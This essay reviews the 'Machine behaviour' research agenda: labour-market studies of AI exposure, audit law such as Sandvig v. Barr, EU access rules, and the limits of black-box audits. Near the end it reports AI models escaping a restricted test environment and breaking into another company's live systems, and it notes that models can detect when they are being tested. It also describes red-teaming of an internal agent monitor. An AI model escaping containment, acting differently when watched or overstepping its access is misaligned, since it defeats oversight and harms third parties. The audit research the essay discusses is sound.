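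Each side has responded to the other. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite Frank's finding and accept that exposed jobs were already losing ground before ChatGPT. They reply that young workers in those jobs gained about 13 points on their peers during the pandemic and have since lost about 30. The first 13 points of that loss had reversed the pandemic gain by late 2022, so the other 17 need a different explanation.

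Frank and colleagues responded in October 2026 that the gap widened gradually instead of jumping at ChatGPT's release, which fits an earlier cause. They added that the effect of controlling for education suggests a weak market for graduates in general. Neither point is decisive. The gap would also widen gradually if companies adopted AI gradually, and Frank and colleagues note that AI has improved continuously. AI could also have weakened the market for graduates, because language models are good at the kind of written knowledge that colleges teach.

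They also disagree about interest rates. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that adjusting for how strongly each occupation reacts to interest rates barely changed their estimate. But they measured those reactions with pre-2020 data, which may not capture how office jobs responded in 2022.

Frank is probably right that something other than ChatGPT started the decline. But the events of early 2022 explain less well why the gap for young workers was still widening in 2026, and AI is a plausible part of the reason.

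### What exposure scores can show

Frank has become more cautious about exposure scores. In 2025 he published a paper with the claim that AI exposure "predicts" unemployment risk in its title. In July 2026 his CV listed a paper under evaluation at *Science*, subtitled "Understanding Potential, Not Prediction". One of its co-authors, Daniel Rock, helped develop the language-model score that Frank uses. By October Frank and colleagues were calling exposure scores proxies and saying that settling the dispute would require records that link workers to employers and show which employers use AI.

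Such records would bring his work closer to the machine behaviour agenda. In both programmes, researchers already prefer observing what happens to predicting it from a machine's design. Rahwan and colleagues doubted that anyone could reliably predict a machine's behaviour from its code, and Frank doubts that anyone can predict job losses from a list of what machines can do.

But Frank mostly studies workers. His labour research represents AI as a score for each occupation, usually based on people or a language model reading task descriptions and judging what AI could do. The review warned against this sort of prediction. Frank got similar results when he repeated his analysis with a score based on actual use of Claude, which partly addresses that concern, but this score measures how much people use Claude for an occupation's tasks, not how well Claude does them or how people respond.

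Customer service illustrates the difference.

| | Frank's labour research | Machine behaviour |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Question | When companies adopt chatbots, do customer service workers lose their jobs or take longer to find one? | When does a chatbot pass a customer to a person, and how do customers and staff adapt to it? |
| Data needed | Hiring, departures, pay and benefit claims by detailed occupation and age, with the date each employer adopted a chatbot | Conversation records, outcomes for customers, and experiments that vary when the chatbot hands over |

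Frank's unemployment records aren't enough on their own to answer even the labour question, because they group customer service workers with other office staff. SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford, has used more detailed payroll records to chart the employment of customer service representatives by age. The chart shows that employment fell among young workers after ChatGPT's release and stayed fairly stable or grew among older ones, but it doesn't show what the chatbots were doing.

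A company that receives 1,000 customer queries a day might have a chatbot settle the 600 easiest. Its staff would then get only the 400 hard ones, so it might stop hiring beginners. Another company might have its chatbot draft replies for staff to check. Beginners may gain most there, since experiments with AI in customer support and other work have found the largest improvements among less experienced workers. Customer service has the same exposure score at both companies, but AI would replace beginners at the first and help them at the second. A labour economist would need to know how the chatbots behave to explain the difference, and a machine behaviour researcher would need employment records to find out whether that behaviour affected anyone's job.

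Frank has also studied situations in which the machine is a participant. His 2024 paper on mixed traffic, with Yutong Zhang, Shihong Ling, Edmond Awad and Na Du, deals with "game-theoretical driving scenarios", in which each driver's best move depends on what the other does. For example, two cars might meet at a one-lane bridge. If both drive on they crash, and if both wait they lose time. A person who learns that automated cars always give way may stop giving way to them, and the manufacturer may then make its cars more assertive. Researchers could not study this kind of hybrid behaviour by giving each driver an exposure score.

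## How people working on AI governance received the paper

Frank took his recommendations to legislators in his brief to Canada's House of Commons. Rahwan and colleagues made fairly modest recommendations at the end of a journal article. They wanted universities and government funders to help design large, neutral studies that people would trust. They cited the Framingham study as an example, in which researchers have followed the health of people in a Massachusetts town since 1948. They also wanted careful oversight of experiments on working systems, because such experiments can harm ordinary users.

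Last, Rahwan and colleagues warned that testing a company's system may mean breaking its terms of service, for instance by setting up fake accounts. It was unclear in 2019 whether researchers who did so risked civil or criminal penalties, but the review proposed no change to the law. It held that people remain responsible for any harm their machines do, as a dog's owner does for a bite. The review gave policymakers little to adopt, which is probably one reason there are few clear uses of it in governance work.

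### Who cites the review

Bandy (2021) makes the clearest use of "Machine behaviour" in *Problematic Machine Behavior*, a survey of algorithm audits. Bandy credits the earlier paper with guiding the idea of "problematic machine behavior". The survey defines an audit as an empirical study of a public algorithmic system that looks for potentially harmful behaviour. Bandy screened more than 500 papers and kept 62, of which 29 dealt mainly with distortion, such as a search engine favouring certain news outlets, and 21 with discrimination.

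Bandy drew on only part of "Machine behaviour". Bandy excluded nine studies of how people experience an algorithm, on the grounds that they were about human behaviour, and five on how an algorithm came to be designed and built. Rahwan and colleagues would probably have wanted many of these included, since they called for research on how people respond to machines and on how machines acquire their behaviour.

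Auditing also had its own foundational literature. To find studies, Bandy searched for papers that cited any of three influential works, including an overview of audit methods by Christian Sandvig and colleagues. "Machine behaviour" was not one of the three, but it was then little more than a year old.

*Ten Hard Problems in Artificial Intelligence We Must Get Right* (2024) and *AI Behavioral Science* both list the review in their references. A reference alone is little evidence of what a writer took from a paper, and *AI Behavioral Science* is not a policy document. Neither reference shows that the review influenced a law.

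The review also has personal links to official work. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific assessment for governments, lists 24 senior advisers. They include Nick Jennings, probably the Nicholas R. Jennings who co-wrote the review, and Thomas Dietterich, who refereed it for *Nature*. Both may have advised on subjects unrelated to the review.

Similar ideas in later work are even weaker evidence of the paper's influence, because anyone who can't look inside a system is likely to think of watching what it does. *AI Agent Behavioral Science* (2025), for example, presents observing AI agents in context as a foundation for governing them, which is close to what Rahwan and colleagues had in mind.

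### Fake job seekers and US law

Alan Mislove, who co-wrote the review, also took the legal problem it describes to court, as a plaintiff in *Sandvig v. Barr*. In March 2020, the US District Court for the District of Columbia ruled in the case, which concerned the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. The Act is the main US law against hacking and makes it a crime to access a computer "without authorization" and obtain information from it.

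Mislove and Christo Wilson, both computer scientists at Northeastern University, wanted to know whether hiring websites rank candidates differently by race, gender or age. They planned to invent job seekers and jobs, then compare where the invented candidates ranked. In the review's terms, this is a within-machine study. Suppose they made 200 pairs of profiles, identical except that one had a man's name and the other a woman's. If 120 of the men's profiles and 90 of the women's reached the top ten, the gap would be 15 percentage points.

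The plan also illustrates the ethical safeguards such work needs. Bandy distinguishes "sock puppets", fake users who only collect results, from "carrier puppets", whose activity changes the real system and may affect real users. A fake job advertisement could waste real applicants' time, so Mislove and Wilson intended to state in every invented profile and advertisement that it was not real. They also had a research ethics board's approval.

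They still expected to break the websites' rules against false information. According to the ACLU, the civil-liberties organization that argued their case, the Act had made researchers and journalists fear prosecution whenever they investigated online discrimination. Mislove testified that he worried about the risk to his students. A Justice Department official said he did not expect charges over such research but would not rule them out.

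The court ruled that breaking a consumer website's terms of service is not, by itself, a crime under the Act. It compared unauthorized access, which involves getting past a barrier such as a password, to breaking and entering. Terms of service are long, change often and go mostly unread, so they give people poor warning of what could send them to prison. If breaking them were a crime, each website could in effect write its own criminal law.

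This was a good but limited result for researchers. The court found that the plan was not criminal, so it dismissed the case as moot without deciding whether the US Constitution protects such research. Companies may still be able to sue over a breach of their terms. The court also left open whether a company could withdraw permission by sending a researcher a cease-and-desist letter. The ruling does not bind courts outside the District of Columbia, according to *DC Court Ruling Reduces Webscraping Risk* (2020), a note on the case by the law firm ZwillGen.

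In April 2020 the Supreme Court agreed to hear an appeal under the same Act from a police officer convicted of searching police databases for personal gain (National Law Review, 2020). In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021) the Court ruled for the officer, holding that people who are entitled to use a database do not "exceed authorized access" merely because they use it for a bad reason. That narrow reading applies nationwide, but the case involved an insider with a valid login, and the Court left open whether limits set only by a contract or policy could ever count as limits on authorized access. Researchers who use fake profiles are therefore much safer from prosecution than they seemed in 2019, though a company could still take them to court.

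The review didn't prompt *Sandvig*, since the plaintiffs sued in June 2016, almost three years before the review came out. If either influenced the other, the lawsuit probably influenced the review's warning about the Act.

### Access rules in Europe

The American rulings reduce the danger of testing a website from outside, but they don't oblige a company to hand anything over. The EU's Digital Services Act does oblige some companies to share data. Under the Act, vetted researchers can request non-public data from very large online platforms and search engines to study certain risks to society in the EU. LinkedIn is large enough to be covered, but the other three sites that Mislove and Wilson named, Monster, Glassdoor and Entelo, are not.

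A researcher studying LinkedIn could ask for records of how real candidates fared, which fake profiles can't provide. But a platform can ask for a request to be changed if fulfilling it would expose trade secrets or weaken the platform's security, and the Act gives researchers no general right to open fake accounts.

AI models come under a separate law, the EU's AI Act. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots. It can also restrict their access to the market and fine their providers up to 3 per cent of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as The Next Web reported that month. These powers go well beyond anything in the review, but independent researchers gain no right to look inside a model unless the Commission appoints them as experts.

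### Is it enough to watch what a system does?

A researcher with full legal protection would still learn only how a hiring website ranks the profiles it receives. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argue in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that this kind of access is too little for a sound audit. They don't cite the review, but their objection applies to anyone who studies machines mainly from outside. They distinguish several kinds of access, and an auditor would learn different things about a biased hiring site from each.

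| Access | What the auditor can examine | What it might reveal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Black-box | Outputs for inputs the auditor chooses | Women's profiles rank below identical men's |
| White-box | The model's internal workings, with the freedom to train it further | The model infers gender from details of a CV |
| Outside-the-box | Code, training data, documents and internal test results | The developer trained the model on past decisions that favoured men |

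Black-box tests are limited because an AI system can receive far more inputs than anyone could try. If a system fails on a share p of queries, the chance of seeing no failure in n independent queries is (1 − p)ⁿ. With a failure rate of 0.1 per cent, an auditor who sends 3,000 queries would see no failures about 5 per cent of the time, so an auditor who sees none can't confidently rule out a rate just below 0.1 per cent. At a million queries a day, such a rate would mean about 1,000 failures daily. The calculation also assumes that the auditor's queries resemble those of real users, and rare failures often depend on unusual inputs.

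Black-box tests also don't distinguish between the parts of a system. If a chatbot refuses a dangerous request, an outsider can't tell whether the model refused or a separate filter blocked its answer. And a developer who knows the tests can correct the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying flaw.

Casper and colleagues use sycophancy as an example. An auditor worried that a chatbot panders to users' politics can compare its answers to conservatives and liberals, but even if every tested answer looks fair, others might not be. With white-box access, the auditor could check whether a user's politics can be detected in the model's internal activity. If they can't, that would be stronger evidence that the model doesn't pander in this way. Detecting them would be less conclusive, since the model might represent a user's politics without this affecting its answers. Casper and colleagues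 accept that such tools are imperfect.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that every auditor should have at least black-box access, because it provides concrete evidence about the particular system under audit. This is compatible with Casper and colleagues' view that black-box access is not enough. But the paper goes too far when it treats the results as guaranteed to match the system's behaviour in practice. Models can sometimes detect that they are being tested, and Bengio and colleagues report that this has become more common.

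Rahwan and colleagues can fairly reply to the black-box objection that mechanism is one of their four questions. They wrote that answering it would require continued work on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. Their question about development also involves examining the training data. Casper and colleagues' argument therefore supports much of what the review proposed.

The review's requests do have a gap, though, because Rahwan and colleagues didn't ask for outsiders to have a right to see more than inputs and outputs. Companies are unlikely to volunteer such access, because auditors might find weaknesses that damage the companies' reputations or create legal liability. In 2021, while lobbying on the draft AI Act, Google told the EU that there would always be better ways, such as input/output auditing, to verify a system's performance than direct access to source code.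 Casper and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated and worry that weak audits will become the norm and give the public false confidence.

### Who tests frontier models in 2026

According to Casper and colleagues, developers still did most of the testing of their own proprietary models in early 2024. Outside testing has since become much more common but has mostly remained black-box. In *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026) found that outside evaluators typically test versions of a model through an interface that the developer provides. Casper also co-wrote this paper, so the two assessments are not independent.

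Outside evaluators also have little time. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI sets a minimum of 20 business days for their evaluations, and *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) found no frontier company that appeared to have allowed more.

Some evaluators have begun to work inside the companies. In March 2026 METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, sent one employee to Anthropic for three weeks to attack part of the system that monitors the company's internal AI agents. The employee found several previously unknown vulnerabilities, which is good evidence that a visitor can find problems the staff have missed. But one person testing part of one system can't show much about how safe the company is overall.

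A harder test came that summer, after OpenAI models escaped from a restricted test environment and broke into the live systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, spent six days at OpenAI investigating what the agents had done. They could not query the model involved or directly access the relevant infrastructure data. They had so much material to review that they had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

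The chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI have since committed to hosting independent evaluators with access similar to employees'. Some outside scrutiny is also becoming compulsory. Illinois's SB 315 requires large frontier developers to hire an independent auditor every year, and the EU's code requires its signatories to have qualified outsiders conduct model evaluations. But the Illinois audit checks whether a company has complied with the law, a narrower question than how its models behave.

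Makers therefore still dominate, though less than in 2019. Outsiders now do some of the testing, but makers largely control what they can see and for how long. Charnock and colleagues recommend continuous assessments in which evaluators get any information they request unless the company gives a specific reason for refusing. Evaluators would publish detailed reports at least every three months, and companies could remove sensitive information but not findings they merely disliked.

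Such assessments would come closer to the neutral, trusted studies that Rahwan and colleagues wanted, but Charnock and colleagues concentrate on how AI companies use their models internally. An evaluator at OpenAI could learn a lot about the company's agents without finding out how job seekers fare when employers use its models to rank them.
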